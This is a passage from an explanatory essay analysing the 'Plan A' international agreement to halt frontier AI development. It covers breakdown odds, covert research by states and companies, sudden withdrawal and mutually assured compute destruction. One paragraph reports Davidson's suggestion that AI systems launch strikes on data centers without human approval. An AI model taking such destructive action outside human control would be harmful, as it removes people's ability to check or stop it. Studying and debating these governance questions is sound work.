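Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the agreement lasts. Astral Codex Ten gives two precedents. The START and New START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined the second, which expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the odds that the deal breaks down or stops working properly within a decade at 48 percent. Its estimates therefore make a breakdown about five times as likely as a successful covert project.

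Suppose the agreement has an even chance of breaking down within ten years, or about 7 percent a year. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding a covert project each year, the agreement has about a 24 percent chance of breaking down before they find it. If keeping the project small and offline cuts the inspectors' chance to 5 percent a year, that figure rises to 57 percent. A small enough project is therefore a fairly good bet for a patient cheater, even if it would be hopeless while the agreement lasts.

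A saved discovery is worth most after a full halt, because nobody else has made progress in the meantime. The AI Futures Project gives this as a reason to be cautious about long halts. In its example, negotiations are still dragging on in 2040, and by then a covert project has made algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is only a few years from fully automated research.

Under Plan A, some of the stored findings would be public, because the participating governments would ban the use of published algorithms they considered too dangerous. Everyone could start using these algorithms as soon as the deal collapsed, so they would give nobody a secret lead, but whoever withdrew first would still benefit.

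### Sudden withdrawal

The end of an agreement would also free its monitored data centers. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson warns that the plan holds back software while the number of chips keeps growing. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing as in 2030, and by 2040 another 100 times as much. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day after a breakdown in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

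The one-day figure is hard to believe because some training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier results, and adding chips can't shorten every step. But even two weeks would leave other countries very little time to respond, and a cheater with a stock of tested methods could move faster. The main weakness of small offline research is that nobody can check the results at full scale, but a state that takes back its own data centers can start checking them immediately.

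Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. The US would keep nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would keep its own in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also need regular permission messages from the other country to keep running. If either side broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy its data centers.

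Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter them from punishing a cheater, since destroying the cheater's data centers would invite the destruction of their own. The punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, which by the 2030s would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. A few days of hesitation might give the cheater enough time to copy its models and new algorithms to a safe place. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but a false alarm disastrous.

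Another option is to limit the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Davidson leans toward starting this way, because countries could add chips later but would hate to destroy existing ones. But better software helps covert projects, while more declared chips don't. A larger stock of declared chips leaves a covert project further behind while the agreement lasts, though it also raises the reward for breaking the agreement openly. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and suspects that the plan's team isn't either.

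One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further by dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, along with many existing chips. The commenter guessed that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train leading models again, which would make sudden withdrawal much less attractive. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But it would make secret chips more valuable, because 100,000 of them give little advantage when the world is full of data centers and possibly a large one when there are almost none.

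### The leader, the follower and the company

A leading state has more to lose than a trailing state by signing an agreement. Daley argues that if a large lead in AI would last, the leader has no reason to accept monitoring that warns its rivals, while a trailing state would welcome the warning. In a reply to a critic of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo agrees that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

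The leader also gains more from cheating. The critic puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. If human-pace research is legal, a country that runs a covert five-year project with slow experiments gains an average of 1.2 years on a rival who complies. The United States would end up nearly two years ahead, while China would spend almost three years catching up and end up about half a year ahead. If only a lead of more than a year matters, the violation is valuable to the United States but nearly worthless to China.

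Plan A would narrow this difference over time by letting China catch up legally on algorithms and much of the computing. That removes one reason for China to cheat while the deal holds. But as Forethought points out, it also improves China's chances in a race after the deal collapses, so China would have less to fear from getting caught in 2038 than in 2031. All this assumes that Chinese leaders think they are behind, and the critic isn't convinced they do, since China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries.

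The two countries would also face different penalties. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing in 2040 and China 20 percent. If each country destroyed the other's working data centers, both would have only the chips they had put in storage. The United States would then have about ten times as much computing as China, according to Davidson's reading of the plan. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American violation, and American leaders would know that. The United States would have less reason to hesitate before destroying Chinese data centers, so the threat of retaliation is more likely to deter China than the United States.

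A company can't hope for military dominance, but it can profit from a small lead. A method that cuts costs by a tenth might be worth hiding even if it has no strategic importance. Suppose the method saves $500 million a year, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding it each year. The company would save an average of $2.5 billion before they found it, so a fine below that amount wouldn't deter it if the fine were the only penalty.

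Governments can impose much harsher penalties than fines, such as prosecuting a company's managers or shutting it out of the monitored data centers it needs to serve its customers. The company also can't easily hide a large number of researchers or thousands of chips without help from a state. The threat of personal punishment may deter its staff even more, since they would have to keep the secret but would receive only a small part of the profit.

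The difficulty is getting a government to punish its own company for a small violation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that leaves important details out of a paper about training data. Its model seems a little smarter, but the benchmarks don't clearly show it. By the time American officials raise the matter with Indian officials, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress more than twofold under these conditions, and expects the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage.
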